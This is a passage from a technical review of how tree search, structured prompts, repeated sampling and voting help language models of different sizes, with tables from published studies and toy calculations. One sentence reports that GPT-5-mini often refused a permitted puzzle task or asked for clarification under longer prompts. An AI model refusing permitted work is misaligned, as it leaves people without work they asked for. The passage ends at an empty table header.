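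The paper's CommonsenseQA results are also contradictory. In the text, small and medium models score slightly above 6%, but in a table Qwen 7B scores between 73% and 81%, depending on the style. Random guessing among five options would score 20%. If one of the four medium models scored 73%, the group would average at least 18% even if the other three got everything wrong. The 6% figure is almost certainly an error. Both mistakes remain in a revised version of the paper.

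The experiment gives reasonable evidence that small models handle these prompts badly, but much weaker evidence that branching itself helps the large ones.

### Structure learned in training

A model might use structured reasoning better after being trained on it. In *ThinkPatterns-21k*, Wen, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on 21,000 requests and replies. They made five versions of the data, each with the same replies but a different pattern of thinking before them. One pattern was a free monologue. The others broke the problem into parts, asked and answered sub-questions, staged a debate between two sides, or criticised a first draft. The debate is the closest of these to the three experts.

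The researchers compared each version with a model trained on the replies alone. The table gives results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. Each figure is the percentage of replies that a language model judge preferred to those of an older GPT-4 model.

| Thinking pattern | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 44.3 | 53.6 | 68.0 |
| Free monologue | 32.5 | 31.2 | 66.2 | 71.6 |
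| Decomposition | 21.9 | 46.7 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| Sub-questions | 26.4 | 46.6 | 62.8 | 68.1 |
| Debate | 25.2 | 42.4 | 50.7 | 70.6 |
| Self-criticism | 30.3 | 39.2 | 62.0 | 71.4 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that models under 30B can benefit from most structured patterns, while structure such as decomposition harms a 32B model. This is roughly the opposite of the claim that elaborate reasoning needs a large model. Their results are more mixed. Decomposition lowered the 32B model's score by 17 points, but the other three structured patterns matched or slightly beat the baseline. Among the smaller models, debate lowered the score at both 7B and 14B, and self-criticism lowered the 7B model's score by five points.

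The results also depend on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, another set of general requests, self-criticism raised the 7B model's length-corrected score by nearly 16 points. With results this uneven and only one model above 30B, the data don't establish a size at which structure stops helping.

They are also weak evidence about search. GPT-4o wrote the thinking in the training data after being shown the final reply and told to steer towards it. A model trained on such a debate is shown the form of an argument between alternatives, but the conclusion was chosen before the debate was written. Most general requests also have no hidden solution that a search could find.

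### When the prompt supplies the procedure

*PRIME* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a structured prompt helping small models most. The PRIME system uses separate agents and backtracking, but the paper's comparison across model sizes covered only two prompts. The task came from the N-queens puzzle, in which a player places N queens on an N × N chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. The researchers placed all but one of the queens and asked for the column of the last one.

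Seven open-weight models from 8B to 120B each answered 200 questions per prompt, on boards from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12. The plain prompt described the board and asked for the move. The optimised prompt listed the rules, told the model to check each column against every queen already placed, gave worked examples and fixed the answer format. Xu and colleagues also removed these four parts one at a time.

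| Prompt | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3-Coder 30B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 24.3% | 45.2% | 57.8% |
| Optimised | 83.8% | 94.3% | 96.4% |
| Optimised, without checking procedure | 58.9% | 78.6% | 88.3% |
| Optimised, without list of rules | 65.4% | 85.2% | 91.8% |
| Optimised, without worked examples | 72.1% | 89.7% | 94.1% |
| Optimised, without format instructions | 79.2% | 92.1% | 95.7% |

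Each doubling in model size added about 7.8 points of accuracy with the plain prompt and about 3.1 with the optimised prompt. (A straight-line fit to the seven published scores gives about 8.8 and 3.2, so the difference may be slightly larger.) The 8B model with the optimised prompt beat the 120B model with the plain one by 26 points, although the larger model was still ahead when both had the optimised prompt. The checking procedure mattered most, and removing it lowered the smallest model's score by three times as many points as the largest model's.

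Some of this narrowing was unavoidable, because the 120B model could gain at most 42 points. It gained 38.6, removing 91% of its errors. The 8B model gained 59.5 points but removed only 79% of its errors. On 12 × 12 boards, the 8B model reached 72%, compared with 91% for the largest model.

The task also needs no search. Suppose the queens in the first three rows of a 4 × 4 board stand in columns 2, 4 and 1. The last queen must go in column 3, the only empty column. This works on every board in the test, since N − 1 queens leave exactly one column free and the researchers guaranteed that a solution existed. Xu and colleagues class 80% of the errors as diagonal conflicts, yet any wrong column on these boards already contains a queen. The models failed at careful bookkeeping that the prompt told them how to do.

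### Following a procedure and exploring

The N-queens prompt specifies which options to consider, how to test each one and when to stop. On the largest board, the full check takes at most 12 × 11 = 132 comparisons and requires no judgement about which option looks promising. A small model that would not have come up with this procedure can often carry it out. The prompt therefore supplies a procedure that larger models are more likely to produce without help.

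The three-expert prompt doesn't supply options, a test or a stopping rule, so the model has to generate good first steps, evaluate unfinished solutions, keep track of what it has rejected and determine when to go back. If small models are worse at these things, their weaknesses will show when they are prompted to explore but not when they are given a procedure to follow.

This would explain why one kind of prompt helps small models most and the other seems to help only large ones. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments gave the same models both kinds of prompt on the same task. Xu and colleagues similarly warn that larger models may keep more of their advantage on open-ended problems, where nobody can write out the constraints in advance.

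### A search procedure for the 8-puzzle

Some prompts give the model a procedure but still leave it with a long search. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, used such a prompt for the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 grid with one empty square until the numbers are in order. The models couldn't run code.

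The search prompt tells the model to prefer boards with a low value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s).

Here g(s) is the number of moves taken to reach board s, and h(s) is the total number of horizontal and vertical steps between the tiles and their goal squares. The prompt also tells the model to keep a small set of boards it has seen and skip repeats. In the first worked example, h starts at 3. Moving tile 8 reduces it to 2, while moving tile 7 or tile 6 raises it to 4, so tile 8 is the one moved. Two more moves chosen the same way solve the puzzle.

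The examples leave out the hard part of the search. A move slides one tile by one square, so it changes h by exactly 1, up or down. If a solution takes L moves from a board with distance h, the number of moves that increase the distance is

(L − h) / 2.

In all three worked examples L equals h, so every move brings the board closer to the goal, and the solutions take only three, five and six moves. The test included much longer puzzles, many of which require moves that increase h. One puzzle printed in the paper starts at h = 11, and the solution shown takes 15 moves, two of which increase h. A model that copied the examples by always choosing the lowest h would miss that solution. The third example mentions returning to an earlier board if progress stalls, but no return is needed.

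Schepanowski and Ling gave each of four models one attempt at 50 puzzles, with up to 64,000 tokens per reply. GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% when the prompt gave only the rules, 22% with chain-of-thought examples and 30% with the search procedure. GPT-5-mini also solved 8% with the rules alone, but fewer with either longer prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with the rules alone and none with either set of examples. Llama 3.1 8B solved no puzzles under any prompt.

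Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the longer prompts helped GPT-5-Thinking and hurt GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini, the evidence of harm is a difference of one puzzle. GPT-5-mini solved at most three fewer puzzles, but it refused the task or asked for clarification much more often, so the longer prompts did change its behavior. The evidence that they helped GPT-5-Thinking is more convincing, since it went from solving four puzzles to 15. However, it solved only four more puzzles with the search procedure than with chain of thought, too few to show that the procedure works better than ordinary worked examples.

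The pattern fits the idea that a stronger model can use a search procedure that a weaker model cannot. It is less informative about size, because OpenAI and Google have not published the sizes of these models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's flagship at the time, not a small model. All of the models are now more than a generation old.

In a further test, a program listed the legal moves and asked the model for one move at a time, up to 50 moves. No model solved any puzzle, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every trial. Schepanowski and Ling take this as a sign of poor planning. But each call showed the model only the current board and its previous move, so it had no record of the boards it had visited. The trial also ended at the first repeated board, whereas a tree-search program would have dropped that board and tried another move.

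The models did better when a program did part of the backtracking. After a failed attempt, the program returned the model to the last valid board and allowed up to three more tries. With the search prompt, a description of the error and the length of the shortest solution, GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose from 30% to 68%. Solved puzzles took about 75,000 tokens and 24 minutes on average. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reached their best score, 18%, when the program restored the board without describing the error. Llama 3.1 8B still solved none.

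## Many independent attempts

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to have a model attempt the same problem many times independently. This requires no tree, no scoring of unfinished work and no controller, so a tree search is worth building only if it does better with the same compute. The results depend on coverage, which is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, and on how well the program picks out a correct attempt. Model size affects these two factors differently.

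### How coverage grows

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each try. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one correct answer is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt is correct with probability p = 0.02, 35 attempts will include at least one correct answer 51% of the time, since 1 − 0.98³⁵ = 0.51. With 100 attempts, this rises to 87%.

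Problems in a benchmark have different values of p, so the benchmark's coverage is an average over all of them:

pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)^k.

Putting the model's average accuracy into the formula for one problem overestimates the share of problems solved. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this happens whenever problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The one-problem formula predicts that nine tries leave 0.5⁹, or 0.2%, of problems unsolved. The true share unsolved after k tries is 1/(k + 1), or 10% for nine tries, and most of those failures come from problems with a very small p.

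In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used this averaging to explain why failure rates often fall much more slowly across a benchmark than on any one problem. On one problem, the chance of failure falls exponentially, because each new try multiplies it by 1 − p. Across a benchmark, the failure rate often falls as a power law, k^(−b). They proved that this happens when the density of problems near p = 0 also follows a power law, proportional to p^(b−1). A small b means many very hard problems and slow progress, because halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many tries, which is twice as many if b is 1 and 16 times as many if b is 0.25.

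### What a vote converges to

With an exact checker, a system can return any correct answer it generates, so its accuracy equals its coverage. Without one, the simplest rule is to take a vote and return the most common answer. As the number of tries grows, the share of each answer approaches the probability that the model gives it, so the vote eventually selects the model's most likely answer, right or wrong. Accuracy across a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems whose most likely answer is right. More tries can't raise that share, although they keep raising coverage.

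How fast the vote settles depends on the margin γ, the gap in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that K votes among m possible answers return the most common one with probability at least

1 − (m − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2).

Since the margin is squared, halving it means four times as many votes for the same guarantee.

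Suppose that, on the earlier problem with p = 0.02, one particular wrong answer comes up 30% of the time. In 35 tries, the wrong answer appears 10 or 11 times on average and the correct one 0.7 times. About half of these runs contain a correct answer, but it ties with or beats the wrong one in fewer than one run in a thousand. More tries make the vote even more likely to pick the wrong answer.

A correct answer can win a vote without a majority if the wrong answers differ from each other. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives the example of 20 responses, eight of which are correct. A vote over nine responses drawn from this pool is right 20.5% of the time if the other 12 all give the same wrong answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different wrong answers.

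With enough attempts, voting moves a model's accuracy on a problem from p towards 1 if its most common answer is correct, and towards 0 if it isn't. Weak models gain little because their most common answer is usually wrong, and very strong models because p is already close to 1. Voting should help most for models in between, which give the right answer more often than any other but still often get it wrong.

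### Two kinds of ceiling

More tries can stop helping for two reasons: the model never produces a correct answer, or it produces one that the program doesn't recognise.

Bay and Yearick measured the accuracy of the vote and coverage over 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, at each problem in MATH-500. A single attempt was correct about 27% of the time. The vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts, while coverage reached 88%. On 43% of the problems, at least one attempt was correct but a wrong answer won the vote. On the remaining 12%, all 256 attempts were wrong. More than half of the attempts were correct on only 20% of the problems, so in most of the vote's successes the right answer won without a majority, because the wrong answers were scattered.

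The other ceiling is clearest in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. Eight Pythia models, from 70M to 12B parameters, were tested on competitive programming problems from CodeContests, and none solved a single one. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. These failures can't prove that p is exactly zero, since a model with a 0.01% chance of success per try still fails 10,000 times in a row in 37% of cases, but no practical number of tries would have helped.

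A better evaluator can recover correct answers that a vote loses, but problems that the model never solves require a better generator. Learned evaluators also make mistakes and don't always do much better than a vote. Brown and colleagues tried voting, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model to select among Llama-3-8B's answers to competition problems from MATH. As the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

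### Repeated sampling at different sizes

Brown and colleagues found that repeated sampling raised coverage for almost every model they tried, from 70M to 70B parameters. Some of the steepest rises came from small models. Pythia-160M's coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% with one try to 57% with 10,000, and Gemma-2B's coverage on CodeContests rose from 0.02% to 7.1%. Given each model's average accuracy, the one-problem formula predicts nearly 100% for Pythia and about 86% for Gemma. Both models fell far short of these predictions, as GPT-4 did on the Game of 24.

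Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, because the mathematics tests check only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought in which Llama-3-8B reached the expected answer on GSM8K, and found that over 90% were sound. They did not do this check for Pythia-160M, a far weaker model.

Bay and Yearick reanalysed the samples from the two Llama-3 models, which allows a direct comparison by size. They could not count votes on MATH because their program could not reliably read the answers.

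| Test and model | One try | Vote | Coverage, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 8B | 77% | 87% | over 99% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 93% | 97% | over 99% |
| MATH, 8B | 27% | – | 98% |
| MATH, 70B | 48% | – | 98% |

On MATH, the larger model's 21-point lead with one try disappeared after 10,000 tries. The smaller model could reach nearly all the same answers, but less often. On GSM8K, voting added 10 points for the 8B model and 4 for the 70B model, which could gain at most 7. This narrowed the gap from 16 points to 10, but the 8B model with thousands of votes still scored below the 70B model with a single try.

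The 70B model missed one GSM8K problem, and the reference answer to that problem turned out to be wrong. The 8B model occasionally gave the same wrong answer, so it was credited with solving the problem. With thousands of tries, even an unreliable model can match a mistake in the answer key.

Brown and colleagues found that, within a model family, coverage curves had similar shapes when plotted against the logarithm of the number of tries, with larger models' curves shifted to the left. If a small model needs ten times as many tries to go from 20% to 40% coverage, a larger one needs about the same increase, but it starts with higher coverage on the first try. Apart from Pythia's failure on code, they saw no sign of a model size below which extra tries stopped raising coverage.

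When an exact checker is available, this rise in coverage translates directly into accuracy. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each, using the project's own tests as the checker. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

### Voting at different sizes

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), the original study of voting, found that larger models gained more. It compared a vote over 40 chains with one chain at temperature zero. On arithmetic, it reported gains of 3 to 6 points for UL2 20B and 9 to 23 points for LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B, although a few results fall just outside those ranges. The table shows two of the six arithmetic tests.

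| Model | GSM8K, one chain → vote | Gain | MultiArith, one chain → vote | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1% → 7.3% | 3.2 | 10.7% → 15.0% | 4.3 |
| LaMDA 137B | 17.1% → 27.7% | 10.6 | 51.8% → 75.7% | 23.9 |
| GPT-3 175B, earlier version | 14.6% → 23.4% | 8.8 | 59.5% → 82.7% | 23.2 |
| GPT-3 175B, later version | 60.1% → 78.0% | 17.9 | 96.2% → 100.0% | 3.8 |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5% → 74.4% | 17.9 | 94.7% → 99.3% | 4.6 |

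The gains follow a model's starting accuracy more closely than its size. Wang and colleagues list both versions of GPT-3 at 175B, yet the later one gained twice as much on GSM8K. It also gained exactly as much as PaLM, which is three times larger and started from a similar score. On MultiArith, the two models with middling accuracy gained more than 23 points each. The weakest model gained 4.3, and the two strongest, which had almost no errors left to correct, gained about as little. The long-run formula predicts this hump. On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose by the largest factor, 1.8, but by the fewest points.

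Most of the benefit came from the first five or ten chains. Taking fewer samples has given more mixed results in very small models. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) took five votes from Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at full precision and in a compressed 4-bit version. Voting changed accuracy by between −3 and +7 points compared with one answer at temperature zero. The only loss was for the compressed Qwen model on MATH-500, where, out of 200 problems, voting changed 14 answers from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

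When voting turned a right answer into a wrong one, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes in 80% to 90% of cases. In 42% to 67% of cases, the correct answer was among the five and lost. Yang and colleagues conclude that drawing more samples isn't the obvious solution. But two votes out of five don't reliably identify a model's most common answer, and a larger sample would do so better. Llama-3.2-1B, a model of similar size, gained 18 points on MATH-500 with dozens of votes, although its baseline was random samples, which are often less accurate than an answer at temperature zero.

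Voting works less well on multiple-choice questions because wrong answers are spread over only a few options. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a model that is right 20% of the time on a question can lose at most 20 percentage points there, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70.

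The average gain was also unreliable. Qwen's accuracy didn't rise on the 151 questions that Bahuguna had set aside for confirmation. On these questions, Llama's vote was right only 28.6% of the time when its samples agreed most, although Wang and colleagues had found that strong agreement was a reliable sign of a correct answer on GSM8K.

The strongest models may make few errors for a vote to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) found that 15 samples raised Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500. This removed four-fifths of its errors but used about 15 times as many tokens. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA with 20 samples. Flash-Lite also lost a little accuracy on MATH-500 beyond 15 samples, and Loo argues that extra samples harm models that are already reliable. A plain vote can't cause this harm, because when a model is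 usually right about a problem, more votes make the correct answer more likely to win. Loo used a second model to pick the most consistent answer, and that model may have made the errors. The drop may also be noise, since the test used only 250 questions.

### Eight open models compared

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) is the largest comparison of these strategies. It uses over thirty billion tokens generated by eight open models on GPQA Diamond and three sets of AIME problems. The paper gives the model sizes as 7B to 235B parameters, but the smallest model it names has 32B, and DeepSeek-R1, which it also lists, has 671B.

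Agarwal and colleagues compared voting over all replies with voting over only the shortest or only the longest. They also tried beam search, which keeps the partial replies to which the model assigns the highest probability. They concluded that no strategy is best in every case and that the choice depends on how a model was trained. They call a reasoning model "short-horizon" if its shorter replies are at least as accurate as its longer ones on both easy and hard problems, and "long-horizon" if its longer replies are more accurate on hard problems.

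| Kind of model | Models | Large budget | Small budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, DAPO-32B | Vote over many replies | Start many replies, use the first to finish |
| Long-horizon reasoning | Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B, R1-32B | Vote over many replies | One ordinary reply |
| Non-reasoning | Qwen3-235B-Instruct, DeepSeek-Chat | Vote over many replies | Start many replies, use the first to finish |

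The method of choosing an answer matters most on a small budget. Qwen3-32B solved 90% of the AIME 2024 problems with a vote over eight replies, but only 40% when the program used the first reply to finish. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with the first reply to finish (86.7%) than with the vote (83.3%).

Model size doesn't explain the grouping, since both kinds of reasoning model include 32B models and much larger ones. Some models also fall close to the boundary between the two kinds. R1-32B, for example, counts as long-horizon because its longer replies to hard problems were correct 34% of the time, compared with 33% for its shorter ones.

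Voting had the highest published accuracy, or tied for it, in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and test. In several of the others it trailed only slightly, and each of the two AIME 2025 sets has only 15 problems, so one problem changes accuracy by 6.7 points. The table doesn't include accuracy for a single ordinary reply, so we can't tell from it whether voting helped larger models more.

Wider beams did not improve beam search and often made it worse. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 33.3% with beam search and 83.3% with voting, using a similar number of tokens. This is weak evidence against Tree of Thoughts because beam search kept the most probable text rather than using an evaluator to judge the reasoning, and the most probable continuations tend to be alike.

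### How training changes what more tries can buy

If a few very hard problems determine how slowly coverage grows, then making those problems easier also makes extra attempts more valuable. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) works this out for a linear predictor trained on N examples, which is far simpler than a language model and can be solved with algebra.

Each problem in Levi's model has a target that varies randomly around a mean, and the amount of variation is the problem's built-in difficulty. Most targets vary little, but a few vary enormously. After training, the predictor makes one fixed prediction per problem. Each try draws a new target and succeeds if that target falls within a set distance of the prediction. In a language model, the answers vary and the target stays fixed, but Levi shows that this difference doesn't change how fast failures decline in the long run.

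A problem can be hard here because its target varies widely, or because the predictor has learned the mean badly. The failure rate after k tries has a term for each:

failure rate ≈ A·k^(−β) + B·k^(−γ).

The exponent β depends only on the problems' built-in difficulties, so training can't change it. The exponent γ grows as the predictor's average squared error shrinks. After many attempts, the term with the smaller exponent dominates because it falls more slowly. With little training, γ is the smaller exponent, and many problems of moderate difficulty behave like very hard ones. More training raises γ until it passes β, and from then on only the truly hard problems limit coverage.

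If β is 1 and an undertrained predictor has a γ of 0.5, halving its failures takes four times as many tries. Once training has raised γ above 1, it takes only twice as many. Levi recommends putting resources into training until the exponent stops rising, and into extra tries after that. The calculation assumes a perfect checker, so it applies to coverage and doesn't help when a program can't recognise the right answer.

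A small experiment with language models fits the prediction. Levi trained Flan-T5-small, an early Google model, on between 10 and 6,309 GSM8K solutions written by a larger model. The more examples the model was trained on, the faster failures fell as tries increased, until the improvement levelled off. Levi only conjectures that the same holds for large language models.

The theory also varies the amount of training data but not the number of parameters. Brown and colleagues tested size directly and found that larger models need fewer tries by a roughly constant factor, with coverage curves of similar slope. This doesn't contradict Levi, whose exponent describes the last few failures after very many tries, while Brown and colleagues compared whole curves. But it doesn't support the idea that extra tries become more productive as a model gains parameters.

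## How the quality of proposed steps depends on model size

Tree search makes several attempts at each step of a solution, whereas repeated sampling makes many attempts at the whole solution. The success of a tree search therefore depends on how often the generator proposes a viable step, one that can still lead to a correct answer. Larger models usually propose viable steps more often. As a short calculation shows, this can make the gain from search grow with model size up to a point and then shrink.

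### A toy model

Suppose a solution takes D steps and each proposal is viable with probability q. A single chain makes one proposal per step, so it succeeds with probability q^D. A tree search makes b proposals per step, and at least one of them is viable with probability 1 − (1 − q)^b. If a perfect evaluator always picks a viable proposal when there is one, the search succeeds with probability

(1 − (1 − q)^b)^D.

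The table uses three steps, as in the Game of 24, and five proposals per step.

| q | One chain | Best of five chains | Tree | Gain of tree over one chain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 1.2% | 1 point | 93 times |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 7.6% | 44.4% | 43 points | 28 times |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 48.7% | 90.9% | 78 points | 7.3 times |
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 27 points | 1.4 times |

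The weakest generator gains about one point because its five proposals rarely include a viable one at all three steps. The strongest gains less than the mid-strength ones because a single chain already succeeds most of the time. The gain in points is largest when q is about a half, while the relative gain always falls as q rises. Whether a larger model gains more from search therefore depends on the models' values of q on the task.

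Five chains are a fairer baseline than one, since they also contain 15 proposals. At q = 0.5 the tree is still 42 points ahead, because it can combine a good first step from one attempt with a good second step from another. At q = 0.9 it has almost no advantage.

A weak generator can make up for low quality with more proposals. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, call a generator α-good for a problem if, whenever the steps so far are correct, the next one is correct with probability at least α. Their program samples new proposals until a trained evaluator accepts one, and stops after a number of tries that grows with 1/α but only logarithmically with the number of steps. In the toy model, a generator with q = 0.05 reaches a 95% success rate with about 80 proposals per step, or 240 in total, while independent chains would need about 72,000 steps.

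The proof by Balcan and colleagues also covers a group of generators, as long as at least one of them is α-good at each step. One model could supply the calculus in a solution and another the geometry. But the result applies only to problems where the generators have some real chance of proposing a good step every time, and each extra proposal is another chance for an imperfect evaluator to accept a bad one.

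### What the formula assumes

Besides a perfect evaluator, the formula also assumes that q is the same for every problem and step, and that proposals are independent. In practice, q varies between problems. If it is 0.1 on half of them and 0.9 on the other half, the average is still 0.5, but the tree solves 53% of the problems instead of 91%, and its gain over a single chain drops from 78 percentage points to 17.

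Proposals for the same step also tend to resemble each other. At q = 0.5, if the five proposals contain only two different steps, the success rate falls from 91% to 42%. If all five are the same, it falls to 12.5%, the same as for a single chain.

Asking for a list of steps in one reply also breaks the assumption that the proposals are independent, because the model conditions each step on the earlier ones. The search method in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) needs this independence, so it samples proposals separately and removes duplicates.

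### Viable steps at three model sizes

In *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues measured the effects of the generator and the evaluator separately. An earlier study had concluded that tree search needs an evaluator with at least 90% accuracy, but it had tested only one generator. Chen and colleagues replaced one role at a time with a stand-in, a program that had access to the solutions and made mistakes at a set rate. They tested the stand-in evaluator at five levels of accuracy from 20% to 100%, and the stand-in generator at four levels from 20% to 80%. With the generator set to 40%, for example, each proposal had a 40% chance of being viable.

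The experiments used two kinds of puzzle, the Game of 24 and Knights and Knaves. In Knights and Knaves, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the player works out who is which from their statements. With three characters there are only 2³ = 8 possible answers, and the search labels one character at a time as a knight or a knave.

The researchers tested the proposals of three generators, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. They paired each generator with the perfect stand-in evaluator, so that early mistakes could not affect later steps, and measured the share of proposals that were viable and not duplicates. In Knights and Knaves, this share rose with model size. The 8B model's share was slightly above 50%, about the same as guessing between the two identities.

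In the Game of 24, larger models also proposed a higher share of viable steps, but that share stayed below 25% for every model at the first two steps. There are up to 48 possible moves at the first step and up to 24 at the second. At the third step, when only two numbers are left, the share was above 78% even for the 8B model.

A puzzle in *CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how rare a viable step can be. The task is to make 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the solution is 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4). The only first move that works is 3 ÷ 4. A generator choosing at random from the 48 possible first moves would pick it 2% of the time, and five random picks would include it about 10% of the time.

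All three models have shares below 25% at the hard steps, which puts them in the range where, in the toy model, a better generator gains more from search. The results with stand-in evaluators fit this. On the Game of 24, the 70B model's lead over the 8B model widened as the evaluator became more accurate. The lead also widened, but less, in Knights and Knaves, where tree search beat chain of thought only with a fairly accurate evaluator.

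Some of the smaller models' errors had little to do with choosing good steps. After the third equation, the model had to combine all three into one expression, and the smaller models often copied an example from the prompt instead. A short program could combine the equations without error. The researchers did use a program to discard invalid proposals, such as those that listed the wrong remaining numbers, because some small models produced so many.

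### Crossing generator and evaluator sizes

Chen and colleagues also ran tree search with real models in both roles. Each method produced up to five answers per puzzle. The score is the average share of these answers that were correct, so it can be lower than the share of puzzles with at least one correct answer.

| Generator | Method | Game of 24 | Knights and Knaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Direct answer | 2.28% | 17.63% |
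| 8B | Chain of thought | 1.57% | 17.70% |
| 8B | ToT, 2B evaluator | 0.18% | – |
| 8B | ToT, 8B evaluator | 1.29% | 20.50% |
| 8B | ToT, 70B evaluator | 1.85% | 21.33% |
| 70B | Direct answer | 3.47% | 39.87% |
| 70B | Chain of thought | 10.44% | 40.37% |
| 70B | ToT, 2B evaluator | 10.76% | – |
| 70B | ToT, 8B evaluator | 33.38% | 52.00% |
| 70B | ToT, 70B evaluator | 33.76% | 52.00% |

On the Game of 24, the 8B model scored 1.29% when it evaluated its own steps and 2.28% when it answered directly. The 70B model's score rose from 10.44% with chain of thought to 33.76% when it evaluated its own steps. On Knights and Knaves, the gains over chain of thought were about 3 points for the 8B model and 12 points for the 70B model.

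The larger model gained more, both in points and as a ratio. The toy model does not predict the ratios. It also does not predict the small model's loss, because a tree with a perfect evaluator never does worse than a chain. The loss must come from something the formula leaves out, such as errors by the evaluator or the failure to combine the equations.

The researchers conclude that the generator's size matters far more than the evaluator's, and recommend a large generator with a small evaluator. The first half of that recommendation, using a large generator, is well supported. With a 70B evaluator, replacing the 8B generator with the 70B one multiplied the Game of 24 score by 18.

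The evaluator's size matters more than the claim of marginal gains suggests. With the 70B generator, replacing the 2B evaluator with the 8B one tripled the score, from 10.76% to 33.38%. Search with the 2B evaluator did no better than chain of thought, so nearly all of the gain from search depended on a better evaluator. Moving from the 8B to the 70B evaluator added almost nothing. The paper says that changing the evaluator improved results on the Game of 24 by no more than 13%, but its own table shows a larger gain.

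The table supports the narrower conclusion that an 8B evaluator was good enough for these two puzzles. Judging a position in the Game of 24 mostly requires trying a few calculations with two or three numbers, which an 8B model can often do. The 2B evaluator was a Gemma model and the others were Llama models, so its failure may not be due to size alone. The tests with stand-in generators, which found almost no difference between evaluators on the Game of 24, included no evaluator smaller than 8B.

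Other search methods also depend on the evaluator. In *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026), every method scored substantially lower when Llama-3.1-8B judged its own work than when a reward model trained to grade steps judged it.

### The swap with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The original ToT experiments in 2023 included a similar swap on the Game of 24. OpenAI has not published the sizes of the two models, so the swap compares a weaker model with a stronger one, but not necessarily a smaller model with a larger one.

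| | GPT-3.5 as evaluator | GPT-4 as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 as generator | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-4 as generator | 64% | 74% |

The better generator again made the larger difference, adding 43 to 45 points, but the better evaluator still added 10 to 12.

Without search, a single chain solved 3% of the puzzles with GPT-3.5 and 4% with GPT-4. Search added 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 70 for GPT-4, so a score near zero doesn't reliably predict how much a model will gain. The toy model doesn't explain the difference in gains. Chain scores of 3% and 4% over three steps imply q = 0.31 and q = 0.34, and search with five proposals per step should then solve 60% and 67% of the puzzles. GPT-4 did somewhat better than that, and GPT-3.5 did far worse. GPT-3.5 may have solved a few easy puzzles and had almost no chance on the rest, and its errors as an evaluator account for some of the shortfall.

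The weaker model gained more than GPT-4 on another task, writing a short passage. Tree search raised its average quality score, as graded by GPT-4, from 5.16 with chain of thought to 6.62, and raised GPT-4's from 6.93 to 7.56. GPT-4 also gained little on question sets where its accuracy was already high. Tree search raised its accuracy from 86% to 90% on 100 questions from GSM8K, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA. These results fit the case in the toy model where the generator is already good and search can add little.

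### Newer small generators

Small models have improved a great deal since the 2024 experiment. Song and colleagues tested two Qwen models of similar size with an external verifier.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B, chain → ToT | Gain | Qwen3-8B, chain → ToT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
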